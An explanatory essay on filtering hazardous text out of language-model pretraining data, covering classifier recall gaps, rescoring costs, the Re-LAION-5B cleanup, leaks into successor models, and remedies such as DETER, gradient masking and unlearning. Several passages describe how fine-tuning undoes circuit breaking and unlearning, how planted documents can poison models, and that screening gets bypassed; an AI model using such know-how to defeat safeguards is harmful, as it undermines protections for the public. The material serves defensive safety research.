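Even a perfect classifier can't catch a document that it never reads. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list came from biology papers, and 91.58% of pretraining documents entered the training data without reaching the classifier. A page about chemical weapons with fewer than two biology terms would go the same way. Retraining the classifier would not change that, because the overall recall is

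pipeline recall = share of hazardous documents the list flags × classifier's recall on those documents

Suppose the archive contains 50,000 documents about chemical weapons, and 10% of them contain two biology terms. If the new classifier scores only those 5,000 and catches 95% of them, the pipeline excludes 4,750 documents and admits 45,250, so its recall for the new category is 9.5%.

A developer could easily miss this. Testing the classifier by itself on labelled documents gives 95%, and running the old and new pipelines over the whole archive shows few disagreements on chemical documents, which looks reassuring. The labelled data may have the same gap. O'Brien and colleagues labelled only web pages that the keyword list had flagged, so relabelling those pages under the wider definition would find few chemical documents.

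The smallest fix is to add chemical terms to the existing list. The developer has to run the new terms over every document, but string lookups take very little compute. If the longer list flagged 98% of the new category, about what O'Brien and colleagues measured for their own list on scientific papers, pipeline recall would rise to 93.1%.

A small classifier with high recall can replace the list. OpenAI similarly monitors its products by using small models to select content about biology or self-harm for Safety Reasoner to examine. A selector that recognises only biology would miss chemistry content, just as the keyword list does, so it also has to be updated when the definition changes.

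Otherwise, the developer can remove the first stage and let the new classifier read everything. This avoids the problem but takes much more compute.

### What scoring everything would cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 6.92 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOPs) to score the pretraining data and 7.77 × 10¹⁸ to score the annealing data. The total, about 7.7 × 10¹⁹, is 0.25% of the 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs used to train one model. Their published figure of 0.83% also includes generating synthetic documents, labelling web pages and training the classifier. Together, these three steps took more than twice as much compute as the scoring.

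The classifier read only the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the list had flagged. If documents are of equal length, reading all of them would take

6.92 × 10¹⁹ / 0.0842 ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

or 2.6% of the training compute. Doing the same for the annealing data would add about 0.3%. If the developer also repeated the labelling, synthetic data and classifier training for the new category, the total would be about 3.5%.

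The assumption of equal length probably makes these figures too high, because a longer document is more likely to contain two listed terms. The classifier's size allows a rough check. ModernBERT-Large has about 395 million parameters and needs about 2 FLOPs per parameter to read one token, so reading 500 billion tokens would take about 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 1.3% of the training compute. The two estimates would agree if flagged documents were about twice as long as average, which is plausible. Both assume that the new classifier is as large as the old one and reads each document once.

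The compute needed for scoring grows with the number of tokens, while the compute needed for training grows with both the number of tokens and the size of the model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At the higher of the two rates, scoring those tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²² FLOPs. That is nearly as much as O'Brien and colleagues used to train a whole model, but only 0.3% of what training the larger model would take. However, an archive can be much larger than the corpus made from it. The web corpus used in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, contains only the top 10% of the documents that remained after an earlier round of cleaning. Scoring an archive of 150 trillion tokens would bring the share back up to 2.8%. The developer could instead mark the unused documents as unscored and score them only if a later corpus needs them.

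FLOPs also understate how long the work takes. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is 18% of the time it took to train a model, so the processors must have been idle or running well below capacity for much of the run. A better-organised run can be much faster. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, scoring a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens took only about 579 GPU-hours, partly because the classifier skipped duplicates.

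Published speeds allow a rough comparison of the designs on the 410 million pretraining documents in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Method | GPU-hours per million documents | GPU-hours for 410 million |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter model with a long prompt (Essential-Web) | 198 | 81,000 |
| 4-billion-parameter model trained to label (Idahl and colleagues) | 10.3 | 4,200 |
| 0.5-billion-parameter model trained to label (Essential-Web) | 4.0 | 1,600 |
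| The same small model with a classification head | 1.5 | 600 |

The hours come from different processors, and all of these models except the last wrote out labels for several properties, so only large differences are informative. OpenAI has not published a speed for gpt-oss-safeguard, but reading the corpus with a prompted model of similar size could take several times as many GPU-hours as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Commercial models would cost even more. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $17 and $63 to run a commercial model over 4,000 posts. At that rate, 410 million documents would cost $1.7 million to $6.5 million, whereas the computing contract for all of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining was worth $476,000.

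Prompting a large model is therefore practical for a sample or for documents that an earlier stage has selected. The developer can then train a small classifier on the large model's answers. Essential AI did this with its 32-billion-parameter model, and the small classifier was 50 times faster. Average agreement with the two commercial models fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, but agreement on one category, errors in text extraction, fell from 0.74 to 0.27. A developer who trains a hazard classifier this way should test each category separately.

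### The source, the copies and the changed decisions

The developer should rescore the unfiltered source first because filtered copies are missing the documents that the old definition excluded. A pure widening would keep those documents excluded, but many revisions also narrow some part of the definition, which can make some of those documents acceptable again.

Each distinct document needs only one new score. The corpus in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* repeated high-quality documents two to seven times, and the pipeline scored each document once per file and copied the result to its duplicates. Idahl and colleagues attached their labels to the identifiers in the original datasets, so anyone with the text can look them up. The same lookup can apply new decisions to a filtered copy if its identifiers are intact.

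A matching identifier doesn't guarantee matching text, because someone may have re-extracted the page with different software, translated it or split it into parts. The developer should also compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from the text that change if even one character does. If the hashes differ, the copy needs its own score. Documents that never came from the main source also need their own scores. Half of the annealing data in *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, came from academic papers, an encyclopedia, programming questions and sets of instructions.

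The developer then reviews a sample of the changed decisions, as with any new classifier. If the new definition only widens the old one, the developer can also check for readmitted documents. A wider definition gives no reason to readmit anything, so each readmission is either a regression or a correction of an old false alarm.

### Re-LAION-5B: cleaning a corpus after its release

The best-documented retroactive cleaning is that of LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.8 billion links to web images with their captions, released by the non-profit organisation LAION. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION had always meant to exclude such material, so the cleaning corrected earlier misses, but much of the work was the same as it would be under a changed definition.

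LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report and asked users to delete or clean their copies (LAION, 2024). Between February and April 2024, it received about 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links from two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and a further list from Thiel. LAION had calculated hashes for its own images in early 2023 to protect users against tampering, so it could check the lists against its dataset without opening a link or looking at an image.

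The comparison found 2,236 links, which LAION removed. The Canadian list matched 1,129 entries, the Internet Watch Foundation's list matched 18, and Thiel's matched 1,714, with some overlap. Even Thiel's list would have missed more than a fifth of the links if used alone.

LAION also used scores stored with the original dataset, which estimate how likely each image is to be unsafe. It published two new versions on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. For the first, it removed the roughly 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their text. For the second, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 to remove most sexual content, which took out about 176 million entries. Because the scores were already stored, LAION didn't have to run a classifier again for either version. It still needed the hash lists, since Thiel had supplied hashes for 92 samples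 that scored below 0.95.

LAION reports 5,526,641,167 remaining entries, about 100 million fewer than expected after removing 176 million from 5.8 billion, and doesn't explain the difference. A count for each stage of the cleaning would have made the discrepancy easy to trace.

Users with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete whatever is missing from the new one. The comparison doesn't reveal which of the removed links were illegal, because those 2,236 are mixed in with tens of millions of ordinary removals. A text developer can use the same method to update filtered copies held by other teams without circulating a list of its most dangerous documents. LAION can't make outside users update their copies, but a developer can stop its own training software from loading a withdrawn version.

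The result is also limited because hash lists can't find material that nobody has reported. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse*, LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, claimed only that the dataset was free of suspected links known to LAION's partners.

### What to record for each version

LAION could act on old data because it had kept hashes and scores, though it had not foreseen how it would later use them. A hazard filter needs a fuller record than hashes and scores.

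| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Definition | The full text, its date, and the dated version of any outside list it relies on |
| Labels | The labelled examples, who labelled them, and how well the labellers agreed |
| Classifier | The exact model files and base model, or the full prompt, model version and settings |
| Threshold | The number, with the recall and share excluded that it gave on a fixed sample |
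| Code | The software for extracting and splitting text, and the keyword list |
| Documents | An identifier, hashes of the original file and extracted text, every score, the stages reached, and the decision |

The record should distinguish a low score from a missing one. If a database stored zeros for documents that never reached the classifier, a later developer might conclude that the classifier had processed them and detected no hazard.

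Storing the highest-scoring passage's position along with its score speeds up later review, because an expert can go straight to the part of a long document that caused its exclusion.

These records take little space, so storage cost is a poor reason for keeping only the final corpus. At 100 bytes per document, the entries for 410 million documents would occupy about 41 gigabytes, compared with roughly 2 terabytes for the text at four bytes per token.

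### Whether to keep the excluded text

A developer needs the text of documents it excluded earlier to restore those that were flagged by mistake, test or train a new classifier, or apply a narrower definition later. Web pages change and disappear, so the developer may be unable to download them again.

But a collection of excluded documents is more dangerous than the corpus it came from, because the filter has already done the searching. The concentration of hazardous text rises by a factor of

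recall / share of documents excluded

If the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had caught 98% of the hazardous documents while excluding 8.42% of the corpus, hazardous text would be about 12 times as common in the excluded documents as in the whole corpus. A more precise filter would make the set of excluded documents more dangerous. Much of this text is already on the public web, which reduces the harm of a leak, but a thief would still save the work of finding it.

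Deleting the text and keeping only hashes removes most of this danger, but also most of the benefits. A hash matches only identical documents, so it misses a copy with one changed word, although fuzzier methods can catch some near-duplicates. Without the text, nobody can check whether an exclusion was a mistake or rescore the document with a new classifier or definition. If the developer adds chemical weapons to its definition, hashes of old biology exclusions don't help it find chemical documents.

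Publishing hashes and labels also carries some risk. Anyone with the same web archive could hash every page and use the published list to pick out the hazardous ones. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that someone could similarly use their safety labels to locate harmful content, but they think the risk is limited because the release doesn't include the documents.

For most categories, the developer can keep the source archive unsorted and store the filter's decisions separately, with different people controlling access to each. A thief would then need both to obtain the sorted collection. The most dangerous documents justify stricter treatment. For example, the developer could keep a small encrypted test set that a few experts can use and delete the rest. It could not rescore the deleted documents, but it is very unlikely to want them back in the training data.

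Many countries make it a crime to possess child sexual abuse material, even for testing a filter, so the developer has to delete it and rely on hashes from organisations with permission to handle it. LAION's experience shows that this can work for known images. To test a new classifier on such material, the developer would have to ask one of those organisations to do it.

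## Models and data already derived from the old corpus

Rescoring an archive changes the next model's training data but doesn't change a model already trained on the old version. Each batch of text slightly adjusts the model's weights, and later batches adjust the same weights again, so the finished model has no separate record of a document that a developer could delete. Whatever it learned from a hazardous page stays in the weights, and later models can acquire it from that model.

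### One page through two model generations

Suppose the hazard definition covers only biology when a developer trains model A on a corpus that includes a technical page about chemical weapons. The developer then widens the definition, rescores the archive and excludes the page, but the page's content can still reach the successor, model B.

The most direct route is continued training, where model B starts from model A's weights and so has everything A learned from the page. Rescoring can't catch this because there is no text to score.

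Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, is nearly as direct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a developer that trained one teacher model for general ability and another for safety, then distilled both into a final model. The safety teacher started from the developer's pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), so it would have inherited anything hazardous that the pretraining filter missed. In this kind of distillation, the student model generates text and the teachers supply their probabilities for each token. A classifier can score the text but not the probabilities, which also carry information.

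Model A might also paraphrase the page in a synthetic textbook written to train model B. Comparing hashes would not find the paraphrase, because its wording is new. The new classifier could find it, provided that the developer runs the classifier over synthetic data as well as the archive. But if model A repeats the content in 1,000 passages and the classifier catches 95% of them, model B still trains on 50.

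Rewriting a hazardous document doesn't necessarily make it safe either. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fill their hazardous-proxy papers with false information, hoping that training on the results would mislead a model. Instead, training filtered models on these rewrites often raised their scores on hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the subject to guess better, rather than learning true facts.

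Hazardous content can also reach a new model through interaction logs. If a user asks model A about the page's subject, the developer may later train model B on a log that contains the answer. Rescoring can catch the answer if the developer includes the logs and scores whole conversations, since each short message may look harmless by itself. Logs from a well-filtered model need to be rescored the same way, because users can paste hazardous text into a prompt.

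Finally, someone may publish model A's answer on a website or copy the original page to a new address. Rescoring the archive can't find a page that isn't in it yet, but the current classifier may catch the page when it scores the next web crawl. Nobody seems to have measured how much hazardous knowledge reaches later models through logs or new web pages. If the developer also records in its version records which model produced each synthetic or logged document, it can at least find all of those that came from model A.

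### How quickly a filtered model can relearn

Some of these routes would expose a successor to small amounts of hazardous text late in its training, even if its pretraining data was clean. O'Brien and colleagues tested a much larger exposure by fine-tuning their filtered models on the hazardous-proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text.

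A model trained from scratch on a cleaned corpus should therefore tolerate some leaked text in later stages of training. The result doesn't apply to model A, which has already learned the material. The test questions covered a whole field, so the result also doesn't rule out a filtered model learning a single precise fact from a leaked page.

The amount of fine-tuning was also small, at about 0.06% of the tokens used to train each model, and one attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think good data would be harder to get, since WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions. A stolen collection of excluded documents would remove much of that difficulty.

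Other experiments suggest that filtered models resist fine-tuning much less. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, it predicted the text of such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Much of the gap probably comes from what the studies measured. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured next-token prediction, which also depends on style and common vocabulary that a model can pick up quickly. A developer shouldn't treat 300 million tokens as a general safety margin for filtered models.

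### When the knowledge is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information they hadn't learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of hazardous-proxy papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

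Cleaning a corpus doesn't stop a model with a search tool from using a page that the filter excluded. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering correctly even with the abstract in the prompt, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

These questions mostly test reading comprehension, and a person with the same abstract could answer them. They don't test whether a filtered model could combine many retrieved papers into a plan. Doing that might require background knowledge that the filter removed.

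### Cleaning partway through training

A developer may discover a leak while a model is still training and switch to a cleaned corpus for the rest of the run. Rathi and Radford tested something similar by starting their medical filter at different points in training, with models of up to 521 million parameters. Starting it 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown, so a slowdown of 100 from filtering throughout would drop to about 10. They conclude that most of the gains from filtering come early.

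This is a strong reason not to expect a late switch to repair a model that has trained on a lot of hazardous text. It is weaker evidence about the effect of document order, because a model whose filter starts late trains on medical text earlier but also on more of it, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The unfiltered part also contained the whole field of medicine, whereas a developer who tightens an existing filter may be removing only a few thousand documents, which could do much less harm.

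*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found advantages in starting early, at the beginning of training or 20% of the way through. That study added data meant to teach safer behaviour and tested whether the models stayed safe after fine-tuning on mathematics, so it supports early intervention in general but doesn't show how long a model retains hazardous knowledge.

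### DETER: training against the excluded text

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER (November 2026), filters documents out of the training data and also trains the model to predict some of them badly. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens, and trained on the rest as usual. After every 50 steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, which makes the correct next token less likely.

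The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The unlearning method is RMU, which disrupts a trained model's internal representations of the target subject.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
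| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone. It had little effect on the model's ability to predict general text, but hurt its performance on biology somewhat more, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to preserve.

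Unlike filtering, suppression does not seem to need an early start. In a model with 521 million parameters, starting suppression 60% of the way through training gave 16.0 times the resistance of filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when suppression ran from the beginning. The late start did more damage to the model's biology performance. But the filter ran from the beginning in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show that suppression can repair a model that has already trained on hazardous text.

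The closest test of that used the smallest model. Suppression that started at 60% increased the fine-tuning required even without a filter, but worked considerably better with one. The unfiltered model kept training on medical text until the end, which a developer who had just cleaned the corpus would avoid. Glarou and Jaggi suspect filtering may matter more in larger models, which might have room to retain medical knowledge despite the suppression.

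DETER also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier misses a hazardous document, the document stays in the ordinary training data and out of the suppression set, so suppression counteracts it only if the effect carries over from other documents. The effect did carry over to some extent, since the models also got worse on medical papers and exam questions outside the suppression set. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, that document is removed from the training data, and the model may also be trained against it. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality or systematically test different suppression sets, so the size of either error's effect is unknown.

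Every model in the table eventually caught up with its unfiltered counterpart. Even the 2.09 million tokens that DETER required were only 0.01% of the pretraining tokens. The method slows relearning, at least for medicine in models of this size, but doesn't prevent it.

### Training that tolerates missed documents

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) assume that some hazardous documents will have no label. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject and deletes that part after training. In one experiment, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer.

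Text labelled hazardous updates only the reserved weights. For text labelled harmless, the network runs with those weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally. But once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text mostly updates them too, so the developer can delete much of what the model learned from that text.

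Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the hazard. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part of their 64-million-parameter model, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

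Shilov and colleagues then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general performance, their method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, and restoring it took as much fine-tuning as it did for a model trained with a strict filter. The method needed 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. The models were too small for WMDP's questions to be informative, and Shilov and colleagues expect the method to be as vulnerable as filtering when the prompt contains hazardous information.

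The method would be more useful for missed documents in a known category than for a widened hazard definition. If nobody labelled any chemical documents before training, no part of the network would specialise in them, and the developer would have nothing to delete. The method also has to run during pretraining, so it can't repair model A. Glarou and Jaggi did not compare DETER with this method.

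### Does a small leak matter?

*Deep Ignorance* offers only limited evidence that a few missed documents in a corpus of hundreds of millions don't matter. Its weak filter let through more text than the strong one without raising the model's multiple-choice score on hazardous knowledge. But most of the extra documents were probably harmless, and learning one rare fact would barely change a model's score on a test of a whole field.

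There is also evidence that small leaks matter. In Rathi and Radford's label-error experiment, the first few errors did the most damage. Shilov and colleagues found that filtering lost much of its effect when even a small share of the Spanish text got through. But 1% of that text was about 7 million tokens, far more than a few documents.

Rathi and Radford also recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short passages in English web pages, so a model can learn from fragments that a document filter would probably miss. However, every French passage reinforces the same grammar and common words, while a precise technical fact may appear only once.

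The concern that larger models may learn from a few missed documents comes partly from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to change a model's behaviour. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, a classifier has to miss a smaller share of hazardous documents as the corpus grows. To miss only 100, it needs a recall of 99.9% if the corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents, and 99.99% if it contains a million. But ordinary hazardous pages may affect a model less than planted documents, which attackers design for that purpose.

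Removing every hazardous document might not be enough either. Friedrich and colleagues found that their image generator still produced unsafe images after training on data with none flagged as unsafe, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Fine-tuning it later on only safe images made unsafe outputs more frequent. This differs from O'Brien and colleagues' result with encyclopedia text, perhaps because an image generator can assemble a violent scene from familiar parts, but a language model can't easily guess a technical detail. It is unclear how well a more capable model could work out such details from harmless papers.

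A developer should therefore judge a leak by the documents' content as well as their number. A few pages of textbook material probably add little, since the model can learn the same facts elsewhere. If a page gives rare and precise instructions, the developer should test directly whether model A learned them. Experts can write questions that depend on that page and compare model A's answers with those of a similar model that never trained on it. A wrong answer would not prove that model A lacks the knowledge, because further training or a different prompt might bring it out.

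### What to do with the older model

Retraining from scratch on the cleaned corpus is the most dependable remedy, but it works only if the developer also rescores the synthetic data and logs and doesn't use model A as a teacher. A developer that already plans to train a successor can do this as part of that training at little extra cost.

Resuming from an earlier checkpoint takes less compute, but a suitable checkpoint often doesn't exist. If n hazardous documents are scattered at random through a training run, the first appears on average after a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the run. That is halfway through the run if there is one document, but only 1% of the way through if there are 99, in which case the developer would have to repeat almost all of the training.

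This remedy is much more practical when the hazardous text entered late in training. If it had slipped only into the annealing data of *Deep Ignorance*, for example, a developer could return to the end of pretraining and repeat about 9% of the run. That requires a saved checkpoint and a record of which documents the model had trained on by then. Nobody seems to have published a test of this remedy for hazardous knowledge.

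Unlearning takes far less compute than either, but fine-tuning can undo it. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with the unlearning method RMU recovered its biology knowledge after 13 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 million for a model trained with the weaker of two filters. Rathi and Radford's largest model needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as much after token filtering. Unlearning is therefore better suited to a model whose weights stay private, because outsiders can't fine-tune it freely.

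Distillation can make unlearning last longer. Rathi and Radford cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained new models from scratch to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model and matched the performance of a model trained only on harmless data. The new models don't reuse the unlearned model's weights, where the suppressed knowledge may remain. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of fine-tuning.

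The developer can also restrict model A by limiting it to trusted users, screening its inputs and outputs, and no longer using it to produce training data. This leaves the knowledge in the model, and Rathi and Radford point out that people still find ways around such screening. For a private model with a minor leak, restrictions and unlearning may be enough until a clean successor is ready. If the leak is serious and the developer intends to publish the weights, it should retrain before release, because it can't recall downloaded copies.
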